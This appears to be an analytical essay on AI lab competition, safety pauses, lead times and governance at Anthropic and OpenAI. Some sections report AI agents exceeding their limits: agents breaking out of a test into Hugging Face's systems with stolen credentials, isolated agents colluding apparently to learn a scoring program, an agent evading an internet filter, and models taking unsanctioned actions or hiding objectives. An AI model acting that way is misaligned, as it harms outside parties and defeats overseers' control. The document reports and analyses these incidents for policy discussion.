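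The other causes of the race aren't fully independent of Anthropic. Some of the spending was a response to competition, including competition from Anthropic. Its models were popular with programmers, which may have encouraged other companies to work harder on AI that writes code. Subtracting the effects of the other causes from the total therefore wouldn't isolate Anthropic's effect, because Anthropic contributed to some of them.

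Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, so the dispute is about how much. Better evidence would come from inside rival companies, such as messages showing that managers moved up a launch or cut safety tests short because a new Claude was coming. Emails from Musk's lawsuit show OpenAI's early fear of DeepMind, but no comparable documents show how OpenAI or Google reacted to Anthropic.

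## Whether a lead can be held long enough to spend on safety

A safety-focused lab that makes its rivals hurry may still do more good than harm if it gets far enough ahead to stop and make its systems safe before anyone catches up. Many people who favour building AI have some version of this plan. The lab develops powerful models at least as fast as its competitors, and once the models become dangerous, it uses its lead for testing, repairs and alignment research before going further.

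The plan requires the lab to finish its safety work before its lead runs out. Suppose a lab is four months ahead and stops its capability research. It can test its latest model for six weeks and still have about two and a half months left. But if the tests reveal a fault that takes another four months to repair, the closest rival will catch up about six weeks before the lab finishes. If AI meanwhile doubles the rival's research speed, the rival will close the gap in two months, and the lab will have only about two weeks left after the tests.

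A lab can also slow down without stopping. Let G be the gap, measured in months of research at the usual speed, and let u and v be the speeds of the leader and the rival as multiples of that usual speed. If the rival is faster,

time until the rival catches up = G / (v − u).

| Leader's speed (u) | Rival's speed (v) | Time until a four-month gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 months |
| 0 | 2 | 2 months |
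| 0.5 | 1 | 8 months |
| 1 | 2 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1 | Never; the gap grows by a month every month |

*Illustrative figures.*

If the leader halves its speed, it gets eight months instead of four. If it does this by moving half its researchers to safety, they do no more safety work in eight months than the whole staff would have done in four. But some safety work, such as watching whether a repair holds up in use, takes time no matter how many people do it. However, the lab's models keep becoming more capable during those eight months, so there is more to make safe.

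The lab also has to judge when it has done enough safety work. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic reported that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not produced agreement about how much risk various models posed. The 2026 version of the policy no longer commits Anthropic to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another developer has already released one. Anthropic argued that holding back while competitors went ahead would not make the world safer. Anthropic may therefore stop holding back when it loses its lead, even if it hasn't finished the safety work.

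### How long the leads are

Amodei was giving an executive's judgement when he estimated that the leading American labs are at most a few months apart and six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. The research institute Epoch AI has measured some of these gaps, and in January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open models lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the open models included American ones, such as Meta's.

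Comparisons from November 2026 suggest that leads had become very short. According to Freedom Bunker, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, two months after Astra's launch. Anthropic released its most powerful models yet on 9 November. Nine days later Google released Gemini Neon, which Google said ranked first on an index of coding agents.

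The length of a lead also depends on when one starts counting. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, in February 2026, and made them generally available in June. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in early October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Anthropic's lead in this one skill therefore lasted up to eight months from when it first had the models, or at most four from their general release.

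Public benchmarks only compare models that outsiders can test. In late November, people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models that were far more capable than anything they had shipped and too dangerous to release. If that is true, the two companies may be level in public while one is months ahead in private, or the reverse. The private lead is what matters for this plan, because a lab can use its unreleased models for research.

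Benchmarks can mislead even about released models. A programmer who writes the software blog Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic's models improved quickly on well-specified tasks in 2026, but he found that new versions were often worse at his own programming work and went back to an older one. This is only one customer's experience, but a lab could be six months ahead on tests with clear answers and have no lead in the messier work of running research.

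### Holding back a release

Between February and June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the Mythos-class models, while Anthropic built stronger safeguards against misuse by hackers. Amodei wrote in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin reports. He listed this among nine decisions that he said had made AI safer and harmed Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several of the nine cases Anthropic had to act as it did for other legitimate reasons, not all of them obvious to the public.

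Amodei's "model lead" was probably a lead in the models customers could buy. The restriction did not stop Anthropic from using Mythos internally, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses the large productivity gain Anthropic reported among its staff. Anthropic may therefore have given up sales while its research sped up. Its competitors couldn't copy the model by training on its answers.

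Four months was enough for Anthropic to build filters that recognise requests for help with hacking, but making the models reliably stay within their instructions is harder. Freedom Bunker reports that in late July, after the general release, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The restriction on access also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

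### OpenAI after Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's real systems. Hugging Face detected an intruder. About a week later, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability on Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

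METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This fault is hard to fix quickly, because the agents did something nobody had asked for while pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them.

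OpenAI then slowed its development as well as its releases. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in another run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different problem, that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

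News came on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

Yet by November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which was level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index. The pauses and the cancelled release may have delayed OpenAI by some weeks, but it didn't visibly fall behind. That summer, its rivals Meta and Google both disclosed that their models had hacked into other companies during cybersecurity tests. A pause harms a lab's position less if its competitors run into the same trouble and also stop to deal with it.

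### Delaying a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced on X that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to make it more secure and better aligned. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of making a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

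Anthropic is using much of the time to make the model harder to steal. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, more than 18,000 security problems that Anthropic found and fixed in its internal systems, and a plan to replace outside software with its own. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

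This security work may do more to protect Anthropic's lead than to use it up. If a competitor steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, a lead of several months disappears in a day. A lab that plans to stop later for safety work must make sure it will still be ahead then.

The six-week delay will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei admits in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time, but not all. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Its investor prospectus describes continuous, overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier, so it can sell improved versions of existing models while the next one is delayed. However, Anthropic said it would hold back general releases of new frontier models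 until it could detect misuse better.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches, the source for these details, reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Two weeks is a small part of even a two-month lead. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require could use up all of a two-month lead if Anthropic adopted it alone, but not if the labs behind it had to wait too.

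### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see when a lab releases a model, but usually not when it begins training one. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company doesn't say whether anyone will check the logs to confirm that it keeps to the 14-day wait. It also decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capability research.

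There is some independent reason to believe the training delay happened. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks that one in an essay doesn't, so Anthropic likely postponed something, but the filing gives outsiders no way to measure what it lost.

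The embedded evaluators, who Amodei says have begun work at Anthropic, could check both the delay and the 14-day wait, but Anthropic would have to let them publish their findings. When METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research between August and October, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

### Whether there will be a lead to spend

In late November, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attacked the plan itself. CA23 believes that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and that it would then pause and "burn its lead" on alignment research before completing the rapid growth in AI capability and gambling on a pivotal act. CA23 infers this from Anthropic's conduct, and Amodei describes the company's strategy differently, but the objection applies to any lab with such a plan.

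CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when the time comes. That isn't enough for the six weeks of testing in the first example, let alone the repairs. The estimate fits public comparisons from November, in which the best American models were nearly level, but it could be too low if Anthropic's private lead is larger.

CA23 grants that lasting safety from AI is very hard to achieve and that the strategy is one of the few plans anyone has laid out in full. It also says that Anthropic's models are less misaligned in everyday use than OpenAI's, and that the strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. But in that case the lab would have little alignment work to do during the pause, so the length of its lead would hardly matter.

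The strongest reply draws on Plan C, the joint pause that Alexander (2026) defended in *Against SURA* a month earlier. In a joint pause, the lead that matters is the pausing companies' lead over the nearest company that won't pause, not their lead over one another. For example, if lab A is one month ahead of lab B, and B is two months ahead of lab C, which will not stop, then A and B's lead over C matters rather than A's one-month lead over B.

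| Who pauses | First rival to catch up | Time available to A |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | B | 1 month |
| A and B | C | 3 months |

*Illustrative figures.*

A gains two months from the agreement. But C reaches B's level after two months, so during the third month B has to let C, a careless competitor, overtake it while A is still ahead. B may not agree to that unless A promises to share its results or its model. Adding more companies to the agreement would give everyone more time, up to the six to twelve months that Amodei estimates between American and Chinese developers, but any of those companies could also break the agreement.

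Alexander favors pausing so late because the companies will then have systems on the brink of superintelligence to help with alignment research. If such systems could do a year's research in a month, even CA23's short lead might be useful. Alexander also argues that if nobody can stop the race, the companies will have only as much time as their lead gives them, and can use it well or badly. This gives a lab with a month's lead a good reason to prepare carefully for that month, but it is a weaker reason to speed up the race to get that lead.

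A lab that waits until the end will also have to stop when stopping is hardest. An earlier forum post, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, describes a hypothetical period in which a training run might be dangerous, but a more reckless or totalitarian rival is still training and nobody wants to fall behind. The lab would also have to find harmless work for all its capability researchers. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety projects suggests it can do some of this. But the transfer happened when six weeks were at stake and Amodei did not think today's AI could build its own successor.

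Lifland thinks even the whole American lead is far too short to make the risk very low, and doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. Habryka made a similar objection to Alexander's hopes for a lead of six to twelve months. A short lead could still be useful despite these objections, since a lab might use it to reduce the risk from 20% to 15%. But a lab deciding whether to race should count only the reduction it expects from its lead.

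### When AI speeds up the research

Recursive self-improvement could make a lead much larger. If a lab is two months ahead of its rival when its AI takes over the research and makes it five times as fast, then by the time the rival reaches the same point, the lab will have done research that would have taken ten months at the old pace.

But the rival's research now also goes five times as fast. If the lab stops for safety work, the rival does those ten months of research in two. The lab has become much more capable than its rival without gaining any extra time for safety work. It gains time only if the rival can't speed up by as much, perhaps because the rival has fewer chips or worse methods.

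The lab may also lose time if the rival gets the faster AI early by stealing it, copying it or buying access. A lab that wants to protect its lead has a reason to keep its best model for its own research. From outside, this looks the same as withholding a model because it is dangerous, and the lab could have both reasons at once. The 14-day wait gives up a little of that lead, because the lab briefly forgoes the research advantage as well as the sales.

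Nobody knows how much AI progress speeds up when AI helps researchers work faster. Researchers who write code several times as fast still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Redwood Research guesses that the overall pace of AI progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast. Redwood says that under the AI Futures Project's model, they would have to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed with Mythos, or about 40 times normal speed.

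METR's November estimate suggests that the acceleration has already begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. That speed-up is closer to what Redwood Research's guess would imply than to what Anthropic's would, though METR measured something narrower than overall progress. METR also didn't measure whether other labs had sped up as much. Logan Kilpatrick of Google spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", so Anthropic may have gained no time on its closest rivals.

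A lab that plans to spend its lead on safety most needs to know whether AI speeds up the safety work more than it speeds up the rival. In the first example, the lab needed five and a half months for tests and repairs. If the rival's doubled speed leaves only two months, AI has to make the safety work at least 2.75 times as fast. That may be possible for finding and fixing software bugs, since a program can check whether a fix works. It is less likely for deciding whether a model that passes every test is safe, because the people who decide need time to understand the evidence, and the AI that could help them is the model they aren't sure they can trust.

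## Whether the motive survives money and competition

The people who decide how a lab uses its lead also have investors to satisfy and customers to keep, and most of them own shares. They may have founded the lab to promote safety and still end up running it much as anyone else would. This can happen while they remain sincere, through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable.

### How the aim loses its hold

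A frontier lab orders computing power years before it knows what its next model will earn, and it raises money to pay for the order. The investors expect growth, so the lab needs models that customers prefer to a competitor's, and those models take still more computing power. After a few rounds of this, a long delay could leave the lab unable to pay for what it has already ordered. Its managers can see that risk, so investors rarely have to ask them to be less careful.

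Departures change a lab even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 employees doubt that the lab still acts on its aim, and each year 20% of the doubters leave but only 5% of the others do. After five years about 10 doubters and 54 of the others remain, so the doubters' share has fallen from 30% to 15%. Managers hear fewer objections and may think they have persuaded the doubters.

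Some companies have also discouraged people from objecting after they leave. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When this became public in 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the condition. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses into some severance agreements, though without the threat to shares, and began removing them that summer.

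Self-serving judgement is harder to notice, because the argument for entering the race also works as an argument for every later concession. Say a lab believes that its presence at the frontier lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17%. It then drops a precaution, which adds one percentage point, because by its own estimate falling behind the frontier would add three. If it makes the same comparison five times, the risk reaches 22%, and the world would have been better off without the lab. A running total would have shown after the third concession that the lab was no longer reducing the risk. But the people keeping that total would lose their positions, and perhaps much of their wealth, if it showed that the lab was doing no good.

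Promises could protect a lab from the pressure of money and competition, if the lab kept them. A lab that promises to stop at some level of danger gains recruits and goodwill right away, but gives up nothing until a model reaches that level. By then it has more customers, more staff and more to lose. A lab can therefore keep such a promise for years without anyone learning whether it would do so under pressure.

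### The unilateralist's curse

Biased judgement does more damage when anyone can act on it without permission. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their scenario, several people want the same good outcome, and any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is favourable. The most optimistic person then decides for all of them, so harmful actions happen more often than if the group decided together.

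Suppose one more frontier lab would do harm, and five groups of well-meaning founders are each considering starting one. Their estimates of its effect are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation equal to the size of the harm. Each group then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that all five stay out is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so the chance that at least one enters is about 58%.

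Real founders' errors aren't independent, since many of them read the same essays and used to work together. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance would fall back to 16%. But people who think alike may also share a bias. The last column of the table assumes that every group overrates entry by half a standard deviation, in addition to its own random error.

| Who decides | Chance of a harmful entry, no shared bias | Chance with a shared bias towards entry |
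|---|---|---|
| One group alone | 16% | 31% |
| Any of five groups | 58% | 84% |
| Three of five groups must agree | 3% | 17% |

*Illustrative figures.*

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each member of such a group act as if the group were deciding together. The members can share evidence or vote. If they can't communicate, each can require a wider margin before acting. In the example without a shared bias, the chance that anyone enters falls back to 16% if each member enters only when its estimate exceeds the break-even point by about four-fifths of the standard deviation.

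A vote protects less when the voters share a bias, as the last row shows. A founder who consults other people who want to build AI will mostly hear his own view, so he would learn more from people who don't want to build it.

The founders of the safety-focused labs did none of this formally. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came to distrust OpenAI's leaders, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start another lab. Each group acted on its own estimate. Those estimates may all have been right, but this is how we would expect a wrong one to go uncorrected.

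The curse also threatens a joint pause. If five labs agree to a worthwhile pause, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding that it isn't worthwhile, there is again a 58% chance that at least one breaks it.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders said that not needing to earn a return would free it to benefit humanity as a whole. Within two years they concluded that donations would never pay for the computers they wanted. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

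In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board. The employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many employees surely had other reasons for supporting Altman, and the directors explained their decision badly and didn't present it as a dispute about safety. Still, the board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last against the wishes of the staff and the investors.

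Six months later Jan Leike resigned. He and Sutskever had led the team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

In October 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, reportedly on terms that let them ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. That December OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Former employees campaigned against the plan, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined it. After talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

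OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general that the directors would consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security. The investors therefore got rid of the cap on returns. OpenAI's leaders had been willing to give up the non-profit's control as well, but pressure from public officials preserved it.

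Musk, who had donated about $38 million to OpenAI, sued it in 2024, arguing that its leaders had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. OpenAI answered that Musk now ran a competitor and had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control, as the founding emails suggest, though both sides' claims could be true.

Musk's lawsuit made public Brockman's private notes from 2017, in which he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. He also wrote that telling Musk the founders were committed to the non-profit would have been a lie if they set up a benefit corporation three months later. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. In May 2026, after a trial in Oakland, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict in OpenAI's favor therefore didn't settle whether its leaders had betrayed the charity's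 purpose.

Brockman's notes are more useful than the verdict for judging motive. He wrote that he wanted to be rich, and soon afterwards that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He may well have meant both. Such mixed motives do no harm until the safer decision differs from the more profitable one, and by then the person deciding has usually grown richer.

### Anthropic's board

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI during its first for-profit years, and they tried to build more protection into their own company. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation. Vox reported in 2023 that they were handing control of the board to a group of experts whose gains from the company's success would be limited.

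Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes what became of that plan. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters put to stockholders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), this lasts until about three years after fewer than three of the founders remain.

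The founders' share protects Anthropic from one pressure that OpenAI faced, since ordinary shareholders can't vote to put returns first. But it leaves the founders to judge their own trustworthiness. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but not their wish to win or their belief that they are the right people to win.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, the obvious check on them. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The Los Angeles Times finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to change the company's course. OpenAI's directors tried something similar in 2023 and failed, though they faced fewer legal obstacles than the Trust might.

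The benefit-corporation form adds little. Anthropic's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets them give up profit for safety but sets no amount. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over that balance, so an outsider endangered by an unsafe model can't.

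### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed that promise. The new version contains public goals, on which the company reports its own progress, and recommendations for the whole industry.

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if one company pauses, the developers with the weakest protections will take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the commitments, had argued for the change. Mowshowitz reports Karnofsky's view that making such specific commitments was a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

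The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI, an AI governance research centre, largely agreed with Anthropic. GovAI pointed out that the company had not weakened any existing safeguard, and thought an honest statement was better than a promise nobody would keep. But it warned that many companies had modelled their own policies on Anthropic's and might now take their commitments less seriously.

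Kaplan's reason explains only part of the change, because the old policy already allowed for reckless competitors. A clause that Mowshowitz quotes let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic then had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company is now also willing to cross such a threshold first, unless others have explicitly agreed not to. Anthropic could reply that pausing is pointless even when the nearest competitor is a few months behind. That may be right, but it was about as true in 2023, when the company made the promise and benefited from it.

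Oliver Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he considers obviously unworkable for a company with its plans. He also thinks people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but he thinks it will make future agreements harder, both between labs and with governments.

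Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the history of the company's promise to pause with its valuation. Anthropic had the commitment when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and had dropped it by February 2026, when it was worth $380 billion. The blogger doesn't conclude that the money caused the change, which is right because the models had also become much more capable. As models become more capable, a promised pause comes closer to taking effect and would also cost the company more. The dates therefore fit equally well whether Anthropic changed its mind about what works or about what it could afford.

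### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. The public version followed on 26 October, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.1 trillion, based on the shares then outstanding (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

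Anthropic's spending commitments restrict it more than its new shareholders do. By the end of September it had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, which annualizes to about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due in that year.

Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so a delay of a few months wouldn't ruin it. But the remaining $825 billion or so, spread evenly over nine years, would come to about $92 billion a year, which Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing. According to the Los Angeles Times, it can't cancel roughly $500 billion of these computing deals. Many of its customers, however, can leave whenever they like. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter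 of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic tells investors its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also notes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but treats other measures to pace AI development as the whole industry's responsibility. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal business.

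Elsewhere in the prospectus, in 93 pages of risk factors, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. No single insurer could cover a catastrophe caused by AI, and perhaps the whole insurance industry couldn't.

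Anthropic also warns that its models may improve too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the consequences it lists: more safety incidents, intervention by regulators, and damage to its reputation and business. A company has to describe a risk to investors in those terms, but the warning is odd coming from a lab that exists to prevent such a situation, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down if the situation arises. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, sees a governance problem, since investors are funding a race in which capability could outpace safety.

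These warnings are weak evidence of motive, because investors can sue a company that conceals a risk, and a purely commercial lab with the same lawyers would have published most of them too. The benefit-corporation duty may be more informative to investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested the duty might lead some investors to discount the shares. Any discount was hard to see on the first day, when the shares opened at $111.50.

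The listing will also affect the staff. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, while most shares stay locked up for up to 180 days. Once they can sell the rest, employees with doubts will be able to afford to leave. This makes them more independent, but it may speed up the loss of dissenters already seen at OpenAI.

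### What would show a safety motive

An action is evidence of a lab's motive only if a lab with a different motive would have been less likely to take it. Suppose safety and money seem equally likely to govern a lab's decisions. If a lab governed by safety would take some action 80% of the time and a lab governed by money 40% of the time, seeing the action raises the chance that safety governs from 50% to 67%. If both labs would almost certainly have taken it, the chance stays at about 50%.

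In practice, an action must meet three conditions to be good evidence of a safety motive:

- It costs the lab something that a company interested in money or winning would want to keep.
- No commercial benefit is large enough to explain it. A lab that gives up sales this month to win a government contract next month has made an investment.
- Someone outside the lab can confirm both the action and its cost, because a lab with either motive would like people to believe in its sacrifices.

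Evidence against a safety motive has to be something that a lab governed by safety would probably not have done. This rules out much of what critics dislike about frontier labs. For instance, a lab that sincerely believed the argument for entering the field would also build a very capable model.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

On 19 October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic's defence of its leaked draft bill. He asked, in effect, what kind of company Anthropic was, and gave nine grievances, which Mowshowitz reprints:

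1. a team designing Anthropic's own chips;
2. deals for $500 billion of computing power;
3. Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks;
4. heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research;
5. the removal of the unilateral commitments from the scaling policy;
6. a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company;
7. a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals;
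8. the remark that one can't do safety from second place;
9. the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei replied two days later. He said the first four were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, defended the fifth and sixth as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then offered his own list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The table compares each with the three conditions.

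| Amodei's example | Cost to Anthropic | Commercial reason that might explain it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Hostility in Washington | Made rivals do what Anthropic already did | The public support, not the private lobbying |
| Strict biological safeguards | Customers who find them a nuisance | Avoiding blame for an attack | Anyone can test the models |
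| Holding back Mythos | Up to four months of general sales | Rivals couldn't copy it | The release date, not the use inside Anthropic |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Little so far | Reputation | The text |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Federal business and a national-security designation | Publicity and recruits | Court rulings |
| Supporting chip export controls | Some goodwill among chip makers | Holds back Chinese competitors | The public support |
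| Refusing sales to Chinese-controlled companies | Their custom | Makes copying harder | Part of it |
| Detailed reports on its models | Staff time and embarrassing findings | Customers' trust | What Anthropic chooses to publish |
| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Over $50 billion at the offer price, if it is 5% of the company | Goodwill | Company filings |

Anthropic's biological safeguards suggest that its safety motive survives commercial pressure. Constantin reports Amodei's claim that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Fear of blame is a commercial reason to have safeguards, but rivals face the same risk, so it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic would be stricter. Outside researchers could check whether Anthropic is stricter by putting the same questions to each company's models.

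The best outside evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

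The publicity helped Anthropic's app, but no company would get itself declared a national-security risk to make money. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will take a loss on principle. It is weaker evidence about the aim of building safe AI first, because a lab can oppose surveillance and autonomous weapons without being especially careful about losing control of its models. The gift to the public benefit fund has the same limitation, because a company can give money away without being careful about safety.

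Anthropic's support for export controls is the weakest evidence of a safety motive, because the controls restrain its Chinese competitors. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI has stopped supporting them, so commercial interest evidently doesn't lead every American lab to the same position. He finds none of Amodei's nine decisions sinister, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

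Calvin's first four grievances also fail the test, because either kind of lab would design chips, buy computing power and use AI to speed up its research if it thought it had to stay at the frontier. Calling this ordinary business doesn't answer Calvin's complaint that Anthropic behaves like an ordinary business, but showing that its motive has changed requires a different kind of evidence. The remark about second place doesn't show this either, since a sincere believer in the race to the top could make it.

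Dropping the promise to pause counts slightly against a safety motive. A lab driven by money would almost certainly drop such a promise, but one driven by safety might also drop it after coming to think it was useless.

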